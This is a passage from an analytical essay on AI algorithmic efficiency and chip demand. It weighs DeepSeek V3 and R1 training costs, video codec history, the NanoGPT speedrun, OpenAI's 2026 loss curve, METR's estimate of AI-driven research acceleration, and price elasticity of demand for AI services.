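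The $5.6 million is thus roughly what another company would pay to repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's code and data. It is the right number for judging the training method's efficiency, but many headlines wrongly treated it as what a newcomer would have had to spend to build V3.

### A breakthrough or the usual pace

The argument that V3 was a breakthrough began as soon as it was released. Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier 2024 model for less than $6 million. He also quoted Karpathy, who noted that this level of ability was supposed to take about 16,000 GPUs and that companies were already planning clusters of around 100,000. If 2,048 GPUs were enough, much of that planned capacity looked unnecessary, and investors came to the same conclusion a month later.

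Epoch AI and Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling quickly for years, and that V3 was roughly on trend. Epoch AI used a rate of about threefold a year and wrote that V3's gain "should not be viewed as highly unusual".

That conclusion does not follow from the comparison with Llama 405B. At threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years, but V3 came out only five months after Llama, and the trend predicts only a 1.6-fold gain in that time. V3 was far ahead of the trend when measured against Llama, so Epoch AI's reading can be right only if Llama was behind the best methods of its day.

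Meta deliberately passed up a known way to save compute when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" says that Meta chose a standard dense design over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". It also says that the design hardly differed from earlier Llama models, and credits the progress to better data and larger scale. The choice was reasonable for a run that took 30 million GPU hours, since a failure would have been extremely expensive. But the paper it cites for mixtures of experts dates from 2017, and DeepSeek had released V2, a mixture-of-experts model, two months before Llama 405B came out.

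How much of the gap this explains depends on the size of the gain from a mixture of experts. One of the studies cited by Forethought found a sevenfold gain, which would leave only a factor of 1.6, the improvement expected from five months of the usual trend. But Gundlach's team assumed a twofold gain, which would leave a factor of almost six and put V3 well ahead of the trend.

Amodei used a different baseline, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's to train". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in computation. Training V3 for an eighth of Sonnet's cost would therefore have been normal, and he called V3 "on-trend at best".

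DeepSeek's result looks slightly better using his own dates. He put V3 level with American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, and doubling this to account for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3, which is in the middle of that range.

Amodei's calculation has weak points, however. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, did not publish Sonnet's exact cost, and guessed both the rate and the difference in quality. At the yearly factor of 1.57 that the September 2026 experiment measured in small models, the expected saving would be less than threefold, and V3 would have cost about half as much as expected. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claim, made by both Epoch AI and Amodei, that training efficiency improves exponentially.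 Because there is no agreed trend, nobody can say exactly how far V3 was from it.

The following table shows that the choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of trend. It includes Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a ratio from *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

| Baseline | Resources it used, relative to V3 | Its quality, relative to V3 |
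|---|---|---|
| "Other comparable models" in *Brief analysis* | 50 times the cost | not specified |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 times the computation | equal or weaker |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.4 times the cost, if it cost $30 million | better on some tasks, including real-world coding |
| Llama 3 70B | about 2 times the computation | clearly weaker |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.6 times the computation per token | equal or weaker |
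| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.3 times the computation | weaker |

The 50-fold ratio, the largest in circulation, implies that comparable models cost about $280 million. Even Llama 405B would have cost only $62 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. The ratio therefore probably compares the cost of one training run with a much broader kind of spending, or with the cost of a much larger model.

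The bottom row matters most for the argument about chips. DeepSeek used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V2 and, seven months later, 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3. It improved its model partly by using more than three times as much computation, as a company would if computing power still mattered. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* likewise concludes that V3 did not evade existing scaling laws.

V3 was therefore a real advance, probably a few-fold saving over the most efficient models of the previous year and about tenfold over the best-known open one. Epoch AI guessed at the time that DeepSeek was around six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. If so, those companies already had comparable methods when the market panicked but had not published them.

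### R1's reasoning training

R1 started from V3's base model, and its low cost has a different explanation. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each one a reward, mainly for being correct, and then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

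Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Comparing answers within a group replaces the second network that the usual method needs to estimate how good an answer should be.

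*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, trained it on examples of readable reasoning, and then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples.

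The company did not disclose what this had cost until September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the paper. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, creating training examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, those 147,000 hours cost $294,000. Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* could easily mislead, because that figure excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. Before rounding, the two stages together cost about $5.9 million, of which the reasoning training made up 5%. The $294,000 also excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

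Epoch AI had estimated in January that the reasoning training cost about $1 million. Based on the settings in DeepSeek's earlier work, it assumed that R1-Zero had generated about 520 million answers. According to the revised paper, training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero therefore generated about 1% as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed but cost a fifth as much as it had estimated, so each answer cost about 20 times as much as expected. Longer answers may be part of the reason, since Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens and DeepSeek allowed up to 65,536.

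R1 was therefore cheap because its reinforcement learning was brief, not because each step was unusually efficient. Amodei explained in January 2025 that this kind of training was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He argued that for a short time several companies could produce good reasoning models, but that they would soon be spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this stage.

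R1's price added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a 27-fold difference. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin. It later estimated that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a smaller gap of about tenfold.

R1 could even have been good news for Nvidia, because reasoning models need more computation for every question. On the day of the crash, Nvidia praised R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means using more computation to improve a model's answers. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

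### Nvidia, DeepSeek and chips since then

Nvidia soon recovered. It had been worth about $3.5 trillion before the 16.86% fall erased $589 billion, and in July 2025 it became the first company to be worth $4 trillion. Two months later, within days of DeepSeek's disclosure about R1's cost, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a large partnership to build AI infrastructure.

Purchases of computing power also kept growing, at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) described the American data-centre buildout as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks. Amodei had predicted this in January 2025, writing that companies would adopt DeepSeek's methods and spend just as much on better models. The continued growth refutes the fear that spending was about to collapse, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek's efficiency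 caused any of the increase, because spending was already growing fast before V3.

DeepSeek continued with gradual improvements. In 2025 it added reasoning to its main line of models with V3.1 and V3.2. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, suspects that R1 had been mainly a research testbed for methods that the company later used in its general models. V3.2 also introduced sparse attention, which reduced the computation needed for long texts. The V4 models of 2026 reduced it much further, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes them as transformers with a mixture of experts, like V2 and V3. V4.1-Flash uses fewer than half as many parameters as V3 for each token it writes.

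Chinese developers still need chips. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Amodei thought that DeepSeek had probably bought its supply before then. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It considers three ways a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might make up the difference through efficiency.

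A company with a tenth of the leaders' chips could try to catch up by inventing better methods faster. But testing ideas takes computation, and most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments. The richest companies can also pay researchers the most. A company with fewer chips could also copy the leaders' methods. That helps, but the leaders can copy in return, and DeepSeek makes this easy by publishing its designs. If both sides adopt the same more efficient method, the leaders still have ten times as many chips.

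The most promising way is to train on the output of stronger models, known as distillation, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing with Claude. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the smaller model scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1. The gap was larger on GPQA Diamond, at 62.1% against 71.5%, and widened further for smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of skills. The evidence is thin, and Epoch AI does not rule out that a big algorithmic breakthrough could change this.

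### How the premises fare

DeepSeek and Meta used chips of the same generation, so the tenfold difference between V3 and Llama 405B did not come from denser silicon. This supports the commenter's underlying idea that software can deliver a tenfold gain on existing hardware, but the episode provides no evidence on how long a tenfold gain in silicon will take.

The episode also gives some support to the premise about better algorithms. Before V3, an outsider could have assumed that a model of Llama's quality required the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Llama used, but V3 showed that a tenth of that or less was enough. DeepSeek achieved this largely by making known ideas work at scale. Its success therefore shows how much a leading open model could have gained from the best existing methods, but gives little indication of how much new methods could add.

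The claim that DeepSeek caused immediate disruption describes Nvidia's share price far better than it describes the industry. Nvidia lost a sixth of its value in one day in reaction to a training cost that had been public for a month and a design that DeepSeek had largely published the previous May. The companies that buy the chips had the same information and went on to buy more.

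## Whether large gains arrive suddenly

The commenter's claim about near-immediate disruption depends on sudden gains, which put a field far ahead of its own trend in a short time. A fast average rate is not enough, because a field can improve quickly for years without any sudden gain. One way to measure a gain's suddenness is to convert the gain into years of ordinary progress.

If software improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. If that gain came within a month, the field would be about two years ahead of the trend. The September 2026 experiment measured a much slower trend for changes to models alone, and the same gain would put the field more than ten years ahead of that trend.

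Ideas also often produce large gains only years after they are published. DeepSeek-V3's tenfold saving in 2024, for example, came mainly from mixture of experts, a design described in a 2017 paper. The transformer also dates from 2017, and much of its advantage appeared only as training budgets grew. A discovery can therefore go years without affecting the market before it causes a shock.

### Video on demand and the codecs

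The commenter's own example was video compression. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, telephone companies hoped to sell films over fibre lines to every home, using Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a technology that could reserve capacity for each connection. The commenter recalled that almost everyone working on this ignored how much compression could improve. They assumed that broadcast-quality video would need about 50 times the capacity that a standard-definition Netflix stream uses today, and six times that of a 4K stream.

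Those figures are close to the bit rate of uncompressed television. American television in digital studio form has 720 by 480 pixels, 30 frames a second and 16 bits per pixel, or 166 million bits per second. A fiftieth of that is 3.3 million, a plausible rate for a standard-definition stream.

Video compression avoids sending most of this data by leaving out what the viewer's device can work out or the viewer won't notice. The encoder predicts each frame from earlier ones, allowing for movement, and keeps only the differences. It then uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each small block of differences as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns. The eye is less sensitive to the fine patterns, so the encoder rounds them coarsely, mostly to zero, and long runs of zeros take very few bits to store.

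Nasir Ahmed and colleagues published the transform in 1974. By the mid-1990s, the MPEG-2 standard could deliver a good standard-definition picture at about 4 million bits per second, roughly a fortieth of the uncompressed rate. The largest gain in the history of video compression took about two decades to get from a paper to people's homes, partly because television sets needed cheap chips that could do the arithmetic.

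The one real surprise came in June 1990, when General Instrument, an American maker of cable equipment, proposed fitting a digital high-definition signal into a single ordinary television channel. Many engineers had thought this was years away. Within about a year most of the company's American competitors had switched to digital designs, but regular broadcasts did not start until 1998.

Later generations of codecs (standards for compressing and decompressing video) brought smaller gains. Each roughly halved the data needed for the same picture quality, as its designers intended.

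| Standard | Year | Years since the last one | Data for the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPEG-2 | 1995 | | 1 |
| H.264 | 2003 | 8 | about 1/2 |
| HEVC | 2013 | 10 | about 1/4 |
| VVC | 2020 | 7 | about 1/8 |

An eightfold gain in 25 years is 8.7% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 28 years, longer than the roughly two decades estimated earlier for better chip manufacturing. The commenter put the growth of internet connection speeds at 10 to 20 times per decade, or between 300 and 1,800 times over the same 25 years. By the commenter's figures, faster connections did much more for internet video after 1995 than better algorithms did.

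The analogy still works for the period before 1995. The planners made an expensive mistake by treating the data needed per film as fixed when a 40-fold saving was already well on its way. They could have foreseen that saving, but they ignored published work on compression. ATM's backers also thought video needed guaranteed capacity, but today's services send it in chunks over ordinary web connections and store a few seconds in advance.

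Codecs also relied on better silicon, because each generation saves data by doing more arithmetic. Another participant in the thread recalled when a low-power computer needed special hardware to play high-definition H.264 video. A new standard could spread only as fast as people replaced their devices, so even a codec that halved the data in one step would have taken years to halve the traffic.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

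Codec standards bundle years of work into one release, which makes progress look more sudden than it was. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, tracks progress in much smaller steps. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes the task as training a language model to a fixed loss on a collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. Contestants publish their code, so anyone can see what changed between records.

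The contest began in May 2024 with code by Karpathy that ran in 45 minutes. The table shows the largest steps of the next six months, taken from the project's own list of records. It also includes the introduction of Muon, which many developers have since adopted.

| Date | New record (minutes) | Main change | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better step sizes, rotary encodings | 1.43 times |
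| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 1.26 times |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | Several small changes to the model | 1.47 times |
| Early November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra connections between layers | 1.32 times |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.03 | Attention over longer stretches of text, with faster code | 1.43 times |

On 4 December the record reached 4.41 minutes, a tenfold gain in just over six months. The gain came from 13 improvements that averaged 1.2 times each, and none of them reached 1.5 times.

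Progress later slowed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a later period when the record fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, again through many small changes. Cutting the time by 20% every three months would make training about 2.4 times faster each year, which is close to the usual estimates for language models. Early progress was faster because nobody had tuned the starting code for this contest.

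The contest measures time, so it rewards faster code as well as better learning, and some of the tricks may not work in larger models. It also would not reveal a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. Still, the contest gives good reason to doubt that a rapid tenfold gain must have a single cause.

### OpenAI's loss curve in 2026

The strongest recent candidate for a sudden gain comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

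Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the older rate. The newer rate is about seven times the older one, but METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

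OpenAI may have found much better algorithms. Nothing public rules this out, but the other explanations need fewer assumptions.

More computation could explain a good deal of the fall. As a rough guide, the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's team has an exponent of 0.050, so going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 takes

(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.050) ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. The exponent comes from small models and ordinary web text, so the true figure for OpenAI's code could be very different. But the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Over the three and a half years after GPT-4, that would come to almost 300-fold, far more than the law requires. By this crude measure the puzzle is why OpenAI's loss fell so little before 2026, rather than why it fell so much afterwards.

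Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early part of the curve is nearly flat. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. Except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that this stall left OpenAI with a store of unused research. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied all the improvements its researchers had made in the meantime, and used the chips it had accumulated. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long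 enough for a large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim that it is definitely true.

The remaining possibility is that the kink is partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old vocabulary splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, with an average loss of 0.9 per token. If the new one needs only 900 tokens, a model that predicts the same code equally well will have an average loss of 1.0. A change like this could make the curve before 2026 look too flat by hiding real progress, but it could not produce the steep fall afterwards.

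Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may overstate their general progress. Ivanov gives some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and measured their loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures moved closely together, and his results hardly depended on which one he used. The objection could still hold for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than these developers did.

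Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the apparent speed-up is purely an artefact. On 4 December Kaplan published the company's loss curve, which was measured on different text. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up, which is the main reason to prefer gw's explanation for now.

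### Why the tests show no jump

If OpenAI's models had suddenly improved by several years' worth of progress, their test scores should have jumped too. METR found no such jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or in a similar index of its own.

On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a longer answer. A model can get better at reasoning over thousands of tokens without a change in its pretraining loss, and both indices let models write as much as they need. The balance between the two abilities has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next, so a break in one ability may not show up in the scores. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and they published it in a series of notes that METR reviews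 less thoroughly than its reports.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov similarly found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year with newer releases, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall.

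Reasoning may therefore have driven OpenAI's progress while pretraining stalled, and pretraining may have driven some of it in 2026. A buyer of AI services would then have seen fairly steady improvement throughout, even though one ingredient improved suddenly. This matters a great deal for the argument about chips, because an investor would have to notice the sudden gain in a figure that companies hardly ever published before November 2026.

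Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. That version would help considerably in distinguishing between the explanations, especially if OpenAI added the dates of its internal tests.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More computation | Old and new models lie on one curve when loss is plotted against training FLOP |
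| New algorithms | New models lie below the old curve, thanks to methods first tested in late 2025 or 2026 |
| Stored-up research | New models lie below the old curve, thanks to methods that had worked in small tests since 2024 |
| Measurement artefact | The kink disappears on other text, or when loss is counted per character |

Better data would also push the new models below the old curve. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, OpenAI would have to train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, as the September experiment did at small scale.

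### Researchers, experiments and AI

Whatever caused the fall in 2026, the timing of the next large gain depends on how fast companies can search for better methods. Researchers need ideas and the computation to test them. AI can now do some of the research, and it has already found algorithms that people had missed for decades, such as the one for 3SUM. Pachocki wrote that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

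The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal test results, training computation and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

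The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The same data allow less dramatic readings. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a single jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes a reply to METR, suggests that Anthropic merely caught up with an older change. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch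 AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier speedup to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research, because the coding agents of the time were too weak.

This is a serious alternative, and METR's team partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then. AI assistance clearly has some effect. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is far less than eightfold, and a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish.

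### Tadepalli on research computation

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. The argument uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI, and research computation means the chips used for testing ideas rather than for the final training run. METR had ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, but growth in research computation remains a possible cause.

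If AI doubles effective labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. But a company that suddenly has twice as many ideas to test gets more out of each extra chip, so it has good reason to buy more or move some from other work. If it can do so at a constant cost, its best response is to double research computation too, which doubles the pace of progress.

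In that case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and computation for 45%. Applying that split to the 80% that METR credits to AI reduces AI's own share to 44% and attributes the other 36% to chips.

It is not known how far Anthropic behaved like this. Chips are scarce, and each one moved to research is unavailable for training or for paying customers. If the cost of extra chips rises steeply, research computation will have grown less than labour, and more of the credit belongs to AI. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful, METR could also fairly count their contribution as an indirect effect of AI. Anthropic has since begun to publish relevant data. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power.

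Either way, a company that expects AI to find better algorithms has a reason to buy more chips for experiments first.

### Whether the search could feed on itself

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration METR measured compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If the acceleration did compound unchecked, several tenfold gains could arrive within months, and past trends would be a poor guide. But the doubling on which the extrapolation is based may really be a factor of 1.4, and much of it may come from a one-time switch to reasoning models.

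Some algorithms yield larger gains in larger training runs, which is another reason for doubt. If much past progress came from using the same ideas in larger runs, faster research on a fixed number of chips would not reproduce it. By Forethought's figures, holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have eliminated about half of the progress between 2017 and 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has nevertheless argued that scale dependence would slow this kind of progress only a little. One reason to think so is that companies already train at enormous scale. A laboratory that discovers a scale-dependent method today could get a large gain in its next run, without waiting years for its budget to grow. New methods of this kind could therefore bring larger and more sudden gains than the transformer did in 2017.

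Methods that help only at large scale would also be harder to find. Researchers usually test ideas in small models first, where such a method looks no better than the old one, so they may drop it before reaching the scale at which it helps. Finding it could take many large experiments, and AI systems doing the research would need chips to run them, just as human researchers do.

A new pretraining method can benefit customers only after a model has been trained with it. If a large run takes three or four months, the gain will take at least that long to arrive, however quickly AI comes up with the method. Inference methods can spread faster because operators can add some of them, such as speculative decoding, without retraining the large model. If someone found a tenfold saving of this kind, it could reach every data centre within weeks, which comes closest to the near-immediate disruption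 the commenter had in mind.

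## What a tenfold gain does to demand for chips and to competition

A company that can serve its users with a tenth of the computation can cut prices, keep the savings as profit, serve more people or train a better model. If it cuts prices, rival developers can lose customers within days, but Nvidia loses sales only if the company ends up buying fewer chips. The "nearly immediate" disruption the commenter predicted may therefore affect the price of AI services without reducing demand for chips.

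### Prices

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that series, by 80%, and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Both models were three weeks old. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient models, fuller use of the company's hardware, and software that stops agents from repeating finished work. OpenAI had described some of these gains the day before.

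Luna's price fell fivefold, far more than the gains OpenAI has quantified can explain. OpenAI's larger model, Sol, rewrote code for the chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if the two savings multiply, they cut the cost of a token only about 1.4-fold. Older improvements or a thinner profit margin must explain the rest.

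The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5, notes the investor Tunguz (*There's not enough AI*). Willison reported that Google planned to double the prices of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Customers seem to have spent the savings on better models.

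### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If the extra use outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox when DeepSeek alarmed investors.

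Suppose efficiency rises by a factor g and AI companies pass on the whole saving, so that the price falls to 1/g of what it was. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond. Their use of AI grows by a factor of gᵉ, but each task now needs only 1/g as much work from the chips, so

change in chip use = gᵉ / g = g^(e−1)

The table applies this to a tenfold gain.

| Elasticity (e) | Use of AI | Use of chips |
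|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Chip use rises if the elasticity of demand is above one and falls if it is below one. Customers' total spending changes by the same factor as chip use, because spending is the price multiplied by the amount they buy.

Demand for chips can fall instead of rising if AI companies keep part of the saving. When efficiency rises tenfold but the price only halves, chip use is multiplied by 2ᵉ/10, where e is the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers use 2.8 times as much AI, but the number of chips needed to serve them falls by 72%. Full competition would triple the demand for chips in the same case, so Nvidia would benefit from strong competition among its customers.

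The formula also assumes that AI companies can buy as many chips as they want, which was not true in 2026. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year, and probably not in 2027. If customers are already waiting, a more efficient method lets a provider serve more of them with the same chips, and every chip stays busy. Chip sales would fall only if the gain were large enough to meet all the waiting demand.

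### Measuring the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity by comparing companies that host the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices. They used 32,539 daily observations and controlled for the model, the date and lasting differences between hosts. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.11% more tokens. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the formula implies that chip use after a tenfold gain would be between half and 3.5 times its previous level.

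Even the central figure overstates how much demand across the whole market responds to price, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. OpenRouter's software can also choose a cheap host automatically, so some of the response doesn't come from customers' decisions. The team concludes that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run, but leaves the long run open because companies need time to build products around cheaper models.

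OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra while OpenRouter was offering a temporary 50% discount on both, which brought the total reductions to 90% and 60%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold. These figures imply price elasticities of 1.1 and 1.9. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as Luna and Terra but stayed at full price, rose only about 10%.

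Most of that growth probably came from users switching between models. Luna and Terra went from 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other developers' share. Even if their combined use had risen by the full factor of 13.8, total traffic could have grown by only about a quarter (13.8 × 0.7 / 7.8 = 1.24), and some of that growth would have happened without the discounts. Rivals' prices also stayed much the same, so the test can't be used to estimate what would happen if every model became ten times cheaper.

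Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic but finds some signs of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that token use per request by coding agents rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while prices fell for models of a given quality. A strong rebound from lower prices could explain the increase, but so could people giving harder tasks to more capable models. The paper's estimates of the effect of price alone range from slightly negative to slightly positive, depending on the statistical method.

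On this evidence, a tenfold gain across all models would probably reduce the computing power needed for today's AI services in the first few months, if chips were not already scarce. The longer-term effect depends on whether cheaper AI creates new uses, which short-run elasticities cannot measure.

### Why spending may still rise

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that better algorithms would increase spending on computation, but it did not rely on the Jevons paradox. It pointed out that the rebound in energy use is usually too small to cancel the saving, and that drivers mostly save money when cars use less fuel. In water markets, by contrast, efficiency has often increased total use, so no general law can predict the effect in AI.

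Epoch AI gives two reasons why better algorithms could increase spending on computing. Better training methods make large training runs more worthwhile, because each dollar buys a better model. Cheaper AI can also replace other things that companies pay for, above all human labour. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, while computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%. Epoch AI argues that if AI could do every job, companies would have reason to raise their spending on computing a hundredfold.

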